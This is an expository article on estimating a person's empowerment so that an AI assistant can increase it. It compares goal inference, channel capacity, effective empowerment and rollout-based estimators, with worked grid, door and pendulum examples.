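# Estimating a human's empowerment so that an assistant can increase it

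## Helping someone whose goal is unknown

In artificial intelligence, empowerment is a measure of how much influence an agent's actions can have on what happens next. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a video game character, or a person. The measure's inventors proposed it in 2005 as something an agent might try to increase for itself. About a decade later, researchers began to ask whether a machine could instead help a person by increasing that person's empowerment. This assistant would not need to know what the person wants, but it would need to estimate that person's influence over the world from the outside.

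*AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot does not know this. If the robot guesses the destination, it may open only B and leave the person stuck. It can instead work out which open doors would give the person more places to go. Door A is too small for the person, and D leads to the same place as C, so D adds nothing once C is open. The robot therefore opens B and C, and the person gets through.

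The scene is a drawing, not an experiment, and it makes the second approach look a little better than it is, because the robot can open a spare door without giving anything up. If the robot could hold only one door open, B and C would each give the person one new place to go, so counting options would give no reason to prefer the right one.

### Inferring the goal

The usual way to help someone is to learn their goal and help them reach it. The standard formal version of this is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same payoff. The payoff is whatever the human values, which only the human knows at the start. The paper's small example about office supplies is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

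A *state* describes the situation at one moment. In this game, it records how many paperclips and staples the person owns and which round it is, so play starts at (0, 0, 0). An *action* is a move open to an agent. The person moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A *policy* is an agent's rule, usually probabilistic, for picking actions in each state. For example, "two paperclips 80% of the time, otherwise one of each" is a policy for the first round. A *reward* is a number that scores the result. If the person values a paperclip at 0.6 and a staple at 0.4, then 90 paperclips are worth 54 and the mixed batch is worth 50. The robot sees the states and actions but not how much the person values each item.

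Now suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. Anyone who prefers paperclips, however slightly, would do the same. So a robot that began with every possible value equally likely, and that assumes the person chooses as if working alone, ends with an average guess of 0.75 for a paperclip and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. Had the person made one of each, the robot would have inferred indifference and made the mixed batch, worth 50. The person therefore does better by giving up 0.04 to teach the robot that the two values are close. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the assistance game to model this kind of exchange. They also proved that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible rewards.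 However, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe exact solutions as intractable in general.

Much practical work concentrates on one part of the problem, *goal inference*, which means working out a person's goal from their actions in order to help with it. The assistant assigns a probability to each candidate goal and updates the probabilities after every action the person takes. To do so, it needs a *human action model*, an assumption about how likely a person with a given goal is to take each action. The common model treats people as noisily rational, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how reliably people pick the better action. They act at random when β = 0 and almost always choose the best action when β is large.

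A wrong human action model can lead the assistant to infer the wrong goal. Suppose a step left leads towards door B, a step right leads towards door C, and a step has value 1 if it leads towards the person's goal and 0 otherwise. With β = 3, the assistant expects a step in the right direction 95% of the time. If it initially considers both doors equally likely and the person steps left to get around a chair, it becomes 95% confident that the goal is B. The assistant can also go wrong if the person's goal is missing from its list of candidates. That goal then has probability zero, and no later action can raise it, so the assistant divides all its confidence among goals the person does not have.

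Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a case in which the person cannot correct the robot's mistaken belief about their goal. A person and a robot take turns building one of two block shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. The shape the person wants needs the next block at the side, while the rival shape allows it at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as though working alone, so it treats a block at the side as only twice as likely under the true goal as under the rival. If the robot's belief in the true goal was *b*, it rises to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). A belief of 0.3 rises to 0.46, still under half, and the robot completes the rival shape. The same happens from any starting belief below one third, however rational the person is. Placing the block on top instead would be evidence for the rival shape.

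Goal inference can avoid this failure. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot treat the person's move as a deliberate signal, and they prove that in a restricted class of games one such move can be enough to identify the goal. The block example is therefore more an argument against a crude model of human action than against goal inference. Du and colleagues themselves found in simulation that goal inference was the better method when the list of candidate goals was short and correct.

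*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) lists other difficulties that are harder to remove through modeling: people may not know their own goals, and their preferences change. Even an assistant that guesses the goal correctly must still decide how to help. Du and colleagues imagine a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot that knows the destination could carry the person there, or it could clear a path and let the person walk. An assistant that aims to widen the person's options has a reason to clear the path.

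### Measuring influence in bits

To compare one arrangement of doors with another, an assistant needs a number, and empowerment takes its number from information theory.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely rooms has 2 bits. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is zero. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a person has two buttons, one meant to turn a lamp red and one meant to turn it green, and presses each half the time. If the buttons always work, knowing which one was pressed removes all uncertainty about the colour, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp shows the wrong colour one time in ten, the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. If the colour doesn't depend on the button, it is zero.

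Mutual information depends on habits as well as on the world. Someone with a perfectly obedient lamp who presses red nine times in ten has a mutual information of only 0.47 bits between button and colour, although nothing stops them from using green more. A measure of what the person *could* do has to remove the effect of habit, and the definition of empowerment removes it by taking a maximum. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), treated an agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it through its own sensors some steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information it can carry under any way of choosing the actions:

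$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s)$$

Here *s* is the current state, *Aⁿ* is a sequence of *n* actions, *S* at time *t* + *n* is what the agent's sensor registers after those actions, and *I* is mutual information. The number of steps, *n*, is called the horizon. Many later papers replace the sensor reading with the state.

When the effect of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. Suppose the person in front of the four doors can stay put or walk through any open door they fit through. With every door shut, there is one outcome, and empowerment is 0 bits. With B open, there are two outcomes and 1 bit. With B and C open, there are three outcomes and 1.58 bits, and opening A and D as well doesn't change this.

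Klyubin and colleagues studied a similar case on an endless square grid, where an agent can step in four directions or stay still. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its empowerment is 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits respectively. An immovable box blocks some paths, which slightly lowers five-step empowerment near it, to a minimum of 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent now controls the box's position as well as its own. That gain disappears if the agent cannot perceive the box.

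In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) stress that the distribution over actions that achieves the maximum serves only to score a state and does not model what the human will do. Some estimators drop the maximum and use the person's actual habits, which gives a quantity called effective empowerment. The formula contains no goal, so an assistant can use it without goal inference, but this is also a weakness. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct cases in which an assistant that maximises empowerment prefers to give the human wide control over things that none of their possible goals requires.

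### From an agent's own drive to help for others

The 2005 work proposed empowerment as a general-purpose drive that could replace the objectives engineers write by hand for each new task, not as a way to assist people. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, starts with things that different creatures seek: sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee, and money for a person. Each gives the creature more options. Players of the board game Othello also do better, other things being equal, when they have more moves available. The paper's advice is "everything else being equal, keep your options open." It also notes that if all of an agent's actions have the same effect once a predator has eaten it, its empowerment drops to zero. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has a reason to stay alive, even though nobody has told it that death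 is bad.

That property carries over when one agent maximises the empowerment of another. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes a computer-controlled companion for a simple dungeon game. The companion had no explicit model of the player's goals. It chose actions by a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (0.5), its own empowerment (0.2) and its influence over what the player perceives (0.3). When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion killed the enemy. When both were in danger and the player was one hit from death, the companion gave up its own life. The influence term mattered in narrow corridors, where the companion has few moves. If it had maximised only its own empowerment, it would have stayed behind in the open room.

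The same study also showed a problem with planning only a few steps ahead. Characters in such games usually fight as well as ever until their health reaches zero, so a companion looking two steps ahead calculated no loss of empowerment from a wound that would prove fatal in four. The companion protected the player from injuries that were not immediately fatal only after the designers made wounded characters' actions less reliable. The evidence is also thin, because Guckelsberger and colleagues judged the companion by watching it in scenarios they had built for the purpose and left the experience of human players to later work.

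*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) makes the broader proposal of replacing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws with three quantities. The laws require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, but no robot can compute "harm" from a sentence in English. The human's empowerment roughly substitutes for protection, the robot's own empowerment for self-preservation, and the human's influence over what the robot senses for obedience. In one simulation, a laser bars a person's way but does not hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises it would block the laser when the person is near enough to pass. It would avoid standing right next to the person, where it would be in the way.

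Salge and Polani did not present this as a complete ethics for robots. They acknowledged that such a robot might stop someone falling into a pit, but would need to look much further ahead to accept a small restriction now for a large benefit later, as with environmental laws.

### Why another agent's empowerment is harder to estimate

An agent that estimates its own empowerment knows which actions it can take and what its sensors report, and it can learn the effects of its actions by trying them. An assistant has to get the same knowledge about somebody else. Salge and Polani list the requirements: a model that predicts what follows from each action, a way to identify the human in the scene, and some account of what the human can do and perceive. A mistake about perception alone can distort the estimate. In the grid example, an assistant that wrongly believed the person could see the pushable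 box might estimate their empowerment at up to 7.79 bits when it was 5.93.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) argue in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* that an assistant cannot estimate another agent's empowerment just by watching it. An observer sees only the results of the actions the agent took, while empowerment also depends on the actions it never tried. They say the assistant needs the agent's full set of actions and a simulator in which to try them. It must then search over every way of choosing among those actions, which is often infeasible in large environments. An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten.

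The formula does not include the person's policy, but an assistant usually needs to estimate it anyway to predict which states the person will reach. A poor estimate can distort the assistant's behavior. The dungeon companion at first treated every action of the player as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so it tended to keep out of the player's line of fire. Its designers corrected this with a "trust" rule that ignored player actions likely to leave the companion with no empowerment.

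The assistant's own behaviour complicates the estimate further. In the version of the definition that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, the channel from the person's actions to later states includes whatever the robot does in the meantime. Even if door C is open now, it is of little use to the person if the robot will shut it before they get there. The assistant therefore has to re-estimate the person's empowerment whenever it changes its own policy, because each change can alter that empowerment.

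## Choosing which quantity to estimate

Before an assistant can estimate a person's influence, its designer must choose which distribution over the person's actions to use, whether to measure the effect of one action or several, which future state to look at, and what to assume the assistant does in the meantime. Papers on assistance differ on all four choices, and some use the same name for different quantities, so two estimates of "empowerment" may not be comparable.

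One small example shows most of the differences. A person stands at a junction with exits to the north, east, south and west, and each of the four moves leads to a different cell.

### The best possible actions or the actual ones

If the person picked each exit equally often, the mutual information between the move and the resulting cell would be 2 bits. No other way of choosing gives more, so the junction's capacity is 2 bits for anyone standing there. Capacity depends on the state, how the environment works and the available actions, not on anyone's policy (*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

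Now suppose the person goes north 85% of the time and takes each of the other exits 5% of the time. Capacity is still 2 bits, but the mutual information for the moves this person really makes is only 0.85 bits. This second number is effective empowerment, which *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* builds from the following term:

$$I(A^H; S^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(S^+ \mid s, A^H)}{P(S^+ \mid s)}\right]$$

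Here *s* is the current state, *A^H* is the person's current action and *S⁺* is a later state. The average runs over what the person and the assistant actually do. The fraction is the probability of the later state once the action is known, divided by its probability beforehand. When the person goes north, as usual, the fraction is 1/0.85 and its logarithm is 0.23 bits. When the person goes east, the fraction is 1/0.05 and its logarithm is 4.32 bits. The average is 0.85 × 0.23 + 0.15 × 4.32, or about 0.85 bits. Moves the person makes only 15% of the time contribute about three quarters of that average.

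The same paper describes mutual information geometrically, as the distance from the person's average outcome to the furthest outcome they can reach. This is true only if the person chooses actions in the way that achieves capacity, in which case every exit lies 2 bits from the average. For the person who favours north, the furthest exits lie 4.32 bits away, but effective empowerment is 0.85 bits. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for capacity in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. They call capacity "potential empowerment" and trace the distinction between capacity and effective empowerment to a 2011 thesis by Philippe Capdepuy, who called the latter "actualized empowerment". Others call it "on-policy". With the other three decisions held fixed, effective empowerment can never exceed capacity.

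Suppose every exit has a gate, anyone who walks into a shut gate stays at the junction, and the assistant has to shut two gates. Capacity falls to 1.58 bits whichever two it picks, because three outcomes remain. Effective empowerment falls to 0.75 bits if the assistant shuts two of the rarely used exits, and to 0.57 bits if one of the two is north. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment would therefore keep the north exit open, while one that maximises capacity would have no preference. This fits the paper's claim that its objective helps people reach the states they want, and not just any states.

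Both measures can miss a loss that matters to the person, though. If the assistant shuts only the north gate, there are still four distinct outcomes, because "still at the junction" replaces the northern cell. Neither measure changes, although the person now walks into a closed gate 85% of the time. Looking further ahead may reveal the loss if there is a lot to do beyond the northern exit, but neither formula accounts for whether the person got the outcome they were trying to get.

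### One action or several

The original definition of empowerment covers a whole sequence of actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* measures the effect of the current action alone and assumes the person follows their usual policy afterward. This takes much less computation because the assistant does not have to compare every possible sequence, but it can miss influence that depends on a combination of actions. If a lock opens only after two correct button presses and the person seldom completes the code, the first press has almost no measurable effect. A measure over pairs of presses would count opening the door as something the person can bring about.

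A designer who chooses sequences must also decide whether the person can react along the way. Most early work used "open-loop" sequences, which the agent fixes in advance. For example, suppose a gust pushes a person one cell left or right at random along a line of cells, and the person then steps one cell in either direction. If they commit to a step before the gust, their capacity is 0.5 bits, because half the time they end up back in the starting cell and their final position doesn't show which way they stepped. If they can feel the gust first, they can choose between always returning to the start and always continuing the way the wind pushed them. Those two plans never end in the same cell, so capacity doubles to 1 bit.

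Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, expected that including feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would require much more computation. Later theory has tended to include it anyway. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from Capdepuy's version, which includes feedback, because that version is more general. It uses directed information, which adds up, step by step, how much the actions so far reveal about the next state given everything that has already happened. People generally adjust their actions to what they observe, so a version with feedback seems to better describe what a person can do.

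Ji and colleagues handle feedback differently, by replacing the sequence of actions with a "skill", a complete way of reacting to whatever happens, such as "go to the left-hand room". Their effective empowerment is the mutual information between the skill and a later state when every skill is equally likely. The quantity used for assistance has the same name, but theirs does not reflect how often a particular person takes a particular step.

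### How far ahead to look

Suppose the four cells around the junction are dead ends, so the person has to step back after each visit, and suppose they pick an exit at random each time. Their first move has 2 bits of influence over where they are after one step, but none after two, because by then they are back at the junction whichever exit they picked. The choice of a fixed horizon can therefore greatly change the estimate for reasons that have little to do with how free the person is.

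*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* draws the number of steps at random instead of fixing it. After each step, the draw continues with probability γ and otherwise stops, so the chance of looking exactly *k* steps ahead is (1 − γ)γ^(k−1). This geometric distribution has an average of 1/(1 − γ) steps, or ten steps when γ is 0.9. The resulting distribution over future states is the successor measure, in which later states count for less. In the dead-end example with γ = 0.5, the influence of the first move is 0.67 bits, between the extremes of 2 and 0.

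The paper then adds up these values over the states that the person and the assistant visit, multiplying the value at step *t* by γ^t, and gives the name effective empowerment to the total:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(A^H_t; S^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

The total depends on both the person's policy, π_H, and the assistant's policy, π_R, so both appear on the left. The sum gives the assistant a reason to accept a poor position now if that leads the person to a better one later.

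A random horizon still requires a value of γ, and the choice can change which states look best. In one of Ji and colleagues' grids, a narrow opening joins two halves of a room. With γ at 0.5, capacity was highest in the middle of each half, but with γ at 0.95 it was highest at the opening, from which an agent can quickly enter either half.

Very short and very long horizons are uninformative. Salge, Glackin and Polani point out that an agent locked in a small room can have the same one-step empowerment as one in an open field. With a horizon of a hundred steps in a maze of a hundred cells, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so every position has the same capacity, 6.64 bits. The estimated influence of a single action instead approaches zero over a long horizon if the person keeps moving around in the usual way, because the effect of one step fades.

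The designer also has to choose which part of the future state counts. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes in its definition of empowerment a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the state the agent wants to control. This choice makes no difference at the junction, but a person who can also switch lights on and off has more influence over the whole state than over their own position.

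### What the assistant does in the meantime

Imagine that the junction is a turntable. While the person is taking a step, the assistant rotates it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random. If the estimate averages over the four rotations, the person's move gives no information about where they end up, and their influence is zero. If the estimate treats each rotation as known, every move leads to a definite cell, and their influence is 2 bits. Which estimate is right depends on whether the person sees the rotation before stepping. If they do, they can choose any of the four exits, and if they don't, they have no control over where they end up.

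Papers differ on whether to average over the assistant's actions or take them as given. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over them, which turns any unpredictability in the assistant into noise for the person. The definition in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also averages, but its estimator takes the assistant's current action as given. In a test with simulated people, removing that information made learning worse, most of all in grids with many obstacles. The paper suggests that knowing the assistant's action may make the estimate less noisy. However, it also changes the quantity being estimated. If the person and the assistant choose independently in each state, taking the assistant's action as given can raise the mutual information but never lower it. The assistant may then credit the person with control that they cannot use, because they cannot foresee what the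 assistant will do.

Franzmeyer and colleagues take the assistant's actions as given for another reason. They measure the entropy of future states, which include the assistant's position. An assistant that stood in one of two places at random would add one bit to that entropy without helping the person.

These decisions can easily get lost between a definition and the code. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's effective empowerment for a sequence of actions under everybody's actual policies. Its algorithm instead tries each possible first action equally often, moves everyone at random for the remaining steps and records only where the agent ends up. For a person at the junction who always goes north, the definition gives 0 bits one step ahead, but the algorithm gives 2. Assumptions about other people can also affect what the assistant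 does. Yang and colleagues suggest that their assistant had little reason to freeze a bystander because its estimates already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

### A decisive person and a strong wind

The person who always goes north is a hard case for effective empowerment. Every exit is open, so capacity is 2 bits, but effective empowerment is zero because the person's move is always the same. An assistant that maximises capacity would keep at least three exits open, although this person only ever uses one. If it instead maximises effective empowerment one step ahead, it has no reason to keep any exit open, because the score would still be zero if it shut them all, including the north one.

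Someone who leaves by a random exit, by contrast, scores the full 2 bits. Effective empowerment cannot exceed the entropy of the person's next action, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses this limit to build a writing assistant. An assistant might therefore raise its score by leading people to places where they are undecided. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues even call pursuing goals and maximising this kind of information opposite activities, because the first tends to remove randomness and the second requires it.

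The problem is less serious if the person has different goals on different occasions. Suppose that each morning they want to reach one of the four cells, with equal probability, and go straight there. Their influence is zero for any one goal, but 2 bits when measured over many mornings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that when people pursue each goal without randomness, all the measured information comes from differences between goals. So an assistant that pools data from many occasions without seeing the goal gets a sensible estimate. But the theoretical analysis in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* conditions on the full history of states and past actions. On a longer walk, the first few steps may reveal the destination. The remaining steps then become predictable, and the person's measured influence falls.

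A low empowerment score is not always a reason to worry about the person. For example, the writing assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* learns to take over text that is easy to predict, on the grounds that writing it would give the person little influence.

Wind causes trouble for a different measure. Suppose it scatters the person evenly over the four cells whatever they do. The entropy of the future state is 2 bits, as high as it can be, but both capacity and effective empowerment are zero. The two kinds of measure are linked by a simple identity, in which *H* is entropy:

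$$H(S) = I(A; S) + H(S \mid A)$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that this term is zero when the environment is deterministic, so entropy then equals the influence of the person's actual actions. Entropy and influence are therefore both 0.85 bits for the person who favours north in still air. Franzmeyer and colleagues use observed movement to estimate the variety of states a person reaches, and these choice measures can stand in for influence only if the environment is deterministic.

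Suppose an assistant controls a shutter that keeps the wind out, and the person goes north 85% of the time. If the assistant opens the shutter halfway, so that the wind takes over on half of all steps, entropy rises from 0.85 to 1.71 bits while effective empowerment falls from 0.85 to 0.16 bits. An assistant that maximises entropy would open the shutter all the way, while one that maximises capacity or this person's effective empowerment would keep it shut. If the person always goes north, however, effective empowerment is zero with or without the wind. An assistant that maximises it then has no reason to close the shutter, even when the shutter is fully open and the wind carries the person somewhere else three times out of four.

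Weather can also distort a measure of mutual information. If the person watches a weathervane and always leans the way the wind is about to carry them, their action predicts the outcome perfectly without affecting it. Salge, Glackin and Polani therefore require the estimator to rule out any common cause of the action and the outcome. Including the weathervane's direction in the state is enough here, because the person's lean then adds no information about the outcome.

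Given these problems, the case for effective empowerment is mainly about data. According to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the assistant has samples only of how the person currently behaves, not of what they might do under a more powerful policy. At the junction, if an assistant has only ever seen the person arrive in the northern cell, capacity could be 2 bits because every exit is open, 1 bit because the other three exits are blocked, or zero because a conveyor belt carries the person north whatever they do. No analysis of those records can distinguish these cases.

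An assistant needs more information to maximise capacity than to maximise effective empowerment, and this must come from a simulator, other people's behaviour or an assumption. In a grid experiment by Du and colleagues, for example, the assistant assumed that the person could step into any free neighbouring cell. Capacity is also harder to compute. Ji and colleagues know of no earlier method that maximises it at scale in high-dimensional continuous environments, whereas several do so for effective empowerment or something close to it.

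Effective empowerment depends on people's actual behaviour, so options count only as far as people use them. An emergency exit that someone takes one time in a thousand adds about 0.01 bits to their effective empowerment, so an assistant would give up the exit for almost any other gain. Effective empowerment is a reasonable choice when people's behaviour is varied enough to show what they can do. It gives little protection to freedoms that they value but rarely exercise. Any error in the assumed action probabilities also changes the estimate, even if the environment model is perfect.

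The table gives each measure in bits, one step ahead, with all four exits open.

| Person and weather | Capacity | Effective empowerment | Entropy of future state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes each exit equally often, no wind | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Goes north 85% of the time, no wind | 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Always goes north, no wind | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes north 85% of the time, wind takes over on half of all steps | 0.45 | 0.16 | 1.71 |
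| Any habits, wind takes over on every step | 0 | 0 | 2 |

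## Estimating by simulated rollouts

An assistant with a simulator can copy the current situation into it, have the simulated person act at random for a fixed number of steps, and note where they end up. Each run is called a rollout. Du and colleagues run many rollouts from the same state and measure how much the end states differ. They count the distinct end states when positions are cells in a grid, and use the variance of the end states when positions are continuous.

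Both estimators need a list of the person's available actions and a simulator that can start from any state, but they don't need the person's goal or policy. The list can be short. For example, Du and colleagues tested the variance estimator in a video game where the player lands a spacecraft using six actions, which combine the main engine (on or off) with the side thrusters (left, right or off).

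### Counting end states

In the grid, a person walks among blocks that only the assistant can move. The assistant scores a state by simulating 1,000 rollouts and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of the person and blocks. If blocks trap the person in one cell, every rollout ends there and the score is 0 bits. If moving a block lets the rollouts end in eight different cells, the score rises to 3 bits. Block positions add to the count only if the assistant also moves during the simulation.

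*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) introduced the method and used it to control an agent in a block world inspired by Minecraft. The agent had 12 actions and looked 15 steps ahead, which gives about 15 quadrillion possible sequences. It sampled 1,000 of them and counted the locations they led to. Guided only by this count, an agent cut off by a stream of lava usually placed a block over the stream and crossed.

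In a deterministic world, capacity depends only on how many end states are reachable, and one visit is enough to show that a state is reachable. It therefore doesn't matter if random actions reach some states far more often than others. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picks every action equally often, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, but its capacity is 1 bit because it can choose between two outcomes. Counting the distinct end states also gives 1 bit, provided that at least one rollout tries the unusual action.

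The count includes states that the agent can't return from. One agent that Salge and colleagues tested could dig down but not climb. It usually stayed on the surface, but its score included the cells below because it could have dug into them. An assistant using this estimate would likewise count a pit as one of the person's options. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative measure that counts only states the agent can return from.

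### How many rollouts are enough

If a fraction *p* of random rollouts end in a particular state, then *m* rollouts find that state at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. Adding this up over all reachable states gives the number the assistant should expect to find:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{states found}] = \sum_{s} \left[1 - (1 - p(s))^m\right]$$

Suppose the person can reach ten states, so the correct answer is 3.32 bits. If random actions reach all ten equally often, 100 rollouts will almost certainly find them all. Salge and colleagues also tried a lopsided case in which 91% of rollouts end in one state and 1% end in each of the other nine. The formula then gives 1.9 states (about 0.9 bits) for 10 rollouts, 6.7 states (2.7 bits) for 100, and almost exactly ten states (3.3 bits) for 1,000. In a deterministic world, any error is an undercount, because a rollout can miss a reachable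 state but can't end in an unreachable one.

Long, exact sequences are the hardest to find. Someone who can step in four directions can reach the cell 15 steps north in 15 moves only by going north every time. A random rollout does this about once in a billion tries, so 1,000 rollouts have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of finding that cell. The number of rollouts also limits the score, since 1,000 rollouts can find at most 1,000 end states, or 9.97 bits.

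Salge and colleagues see some benefit in the undercount. A state that many action sequences reach is harder to lose, because blocking one route leaves others open. The estimate also responds more to nearby obstacles than to those at the edge of the horizon. These advantages are reasonable for an agent in a block world but less reassuring for an assistant, because people often do things that random actions almost never produce, such as walking the length of a corridor or typing a door code.

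### Replacing the count with a variance

Counting fails in the lander game because positions are continuous. Two rollouts almost never end in exactly the same place, so ten rollouts would give a count of ten nearly everywhere. Du and colleagues use the variance of the end states instead, which is their average squared distance from the mean. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set the simulator to the current state and start an empty list.
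2. Pick an action at random and advance the simulator one step, repeating until the horizon.
3. Add the final state to the list.
4. Go back to the current state and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list holds *N* final states.
5. Flatten the final states into vectors of numbers and return their variance as the score.

In the lander game, *N* is 10 and the numbers are the lander's final positions. The pseudocode for the last step is Var(flatten(*S_f*)), where *S_f* is the list of final states. A programmer could misread this as pooling all the coordinates into one list. Ten rollouts that all ended at (0, 10) would then have a variance of 25, even though the actions made no difference. Calculating the variance of each coordinate separately and adding the results gives the correct value, zero.

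This procedure is fast enough to repeat at every state during training, because ten rollouts with a horizon of *T* steps need only 10*T* simulated steps. The standard exact method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, adjusts the probability of each action sequence until the mutual information stops rising. In the version that Jung and colleagues adapted for continuous states, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. Six actions over five steps give 7,776 sequences, or about 60 million pairs to evaluate, each with many samples. Variational methods avoid this by training neural networks to calculate a lower bound on empowerment. However, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) report in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* that these methods are often unstable in training and need a lot of data. Du and colleagues judged both kinds of method too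 demanding for an assistant that learns while a person plays.

### Why variance can stand in for empowerment

As in the example of the wind, the entropy of the end states overstates the person's influence by however much uncertainty comes from noise. If that amount is the same in every state, it doesn't affect which state scores highest. *C-STEP* (2026) derives this for a system that is deterministic apart from a small, bell-shaped random disturbance. The assistant can then compare states by the entropy of their end states alone. If the end states also follow a bell curve with variance σ², their entropy is

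$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$$

so a larger variance means a larger entropy, and doubling the variance adds half a bit.

Du and colleagues assume that the noise is equal everywhere and small compared with the effect of the actions. The second assumption matters partly because ten rollouts give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the end states are normally distributed, the typical error is about 47% of the true variance. Suppose noise contributes a variance of 100 everywhere, while the person's actions contribute 1 in one state and 2 in another. The assistant must then distinguish total variances of 101 and 102 using estimates that are typically off by nearly 50.

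Using variance also assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve, and when they don't, variance and counting can rank states differently. Suppose that half the rollouts from one state end at 0 and half at 10. Their variance is 25, and there are two outcomes, or 1 bit. From another state, the rollouts end equally often at each whole number from 0 to 9. Their variance is 8.25, and there are ten outcomes, or 3.32 bits. An assistant using variance would score the first state about three times as high as the second, even though the second has five times as many outcomes, because variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are.

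Variance also depends on how often random actions produce each outcome. In the example with 100 actions, call the two outcomes 0 and 1. The variance is 0.01 because only one action in a hundred leads to the second outcome. It would be 0.25 if half of them did, even though the person would have the same two options. Variance depends on units too, so measuring position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 10,000. In a state that combines position with angle, the choice of units can therefore decide whether the assistant tries to increase the variance of position or of angle.

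Variance does handle tiny differences sensibly. If two actions move the lander to almost the same point, a count treats them as separate options, but the variance barely changes. Exact capacity has the same problem as the count. In a continuous world without noise, almost every action sequence has its own end state, so every state gets the maximum score. Jung and colleagues therefore added artificial noise to make nearby outcomes harder to distinguish, and had to find the right amount for each task by trial and error.

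### The pendulum check

Du and colleagues compared their variance estimate with a known result for a pendulum, a rod that a motor turns about one end. A state is a combination of the rod's angle and its speed of rotation. Empowerment is highest when the rod is upright and still, because gravity amplifies a small push in either direction, so different actions soon lead to very different states. When the rod hangs down, gravity pulls it back and the actions make less difference. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) also reports that the motor has the most influence in the upright position.

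Jung and colleagues used this peak by having an agent always choose the action leading to the state with the highest three-step empowerment. The motor was too weak to lift the rod in one go, but the agent swung it back and forth until it reached the top and then kept it balanced there, though nobody had given the agent that goal.

The variance map has the same general shape as the known one. It peaks at the upright position and is comparatively low wherever the rod has too little energy to swing over the top. The pendulum is a nontrivial test: when Zhao and colleagues tried two earlier variational estimators, both learned to keep a ball near the middle of a box, but neither consistently balanced the pendulum.

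Still, the pendulum comparison is weak evidence that variance works in general. Du and colleagues compared the two maps by eye, without measuring the error, and left a rigorous study to future work. A pendulum also moves smoothly and is normally no noisier in one position than in another, so it doesn't test the situations where the estimate is most likely to be wrong. The grid was a harder test because the assistant could use either estimator in it. Replacing the count with the variance made the simulated person's routes longer, and the assistant occasionally blocked the goal.

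### When some places are noisier than others

A conference reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues asked what would happen if a wheelchair used this estimate to help its occupant. Someone who crosses a road through traffic could end up in many different places, so the variance is higher than for someone who uses a pedestrian crossing and almost certainly reaches the other side.

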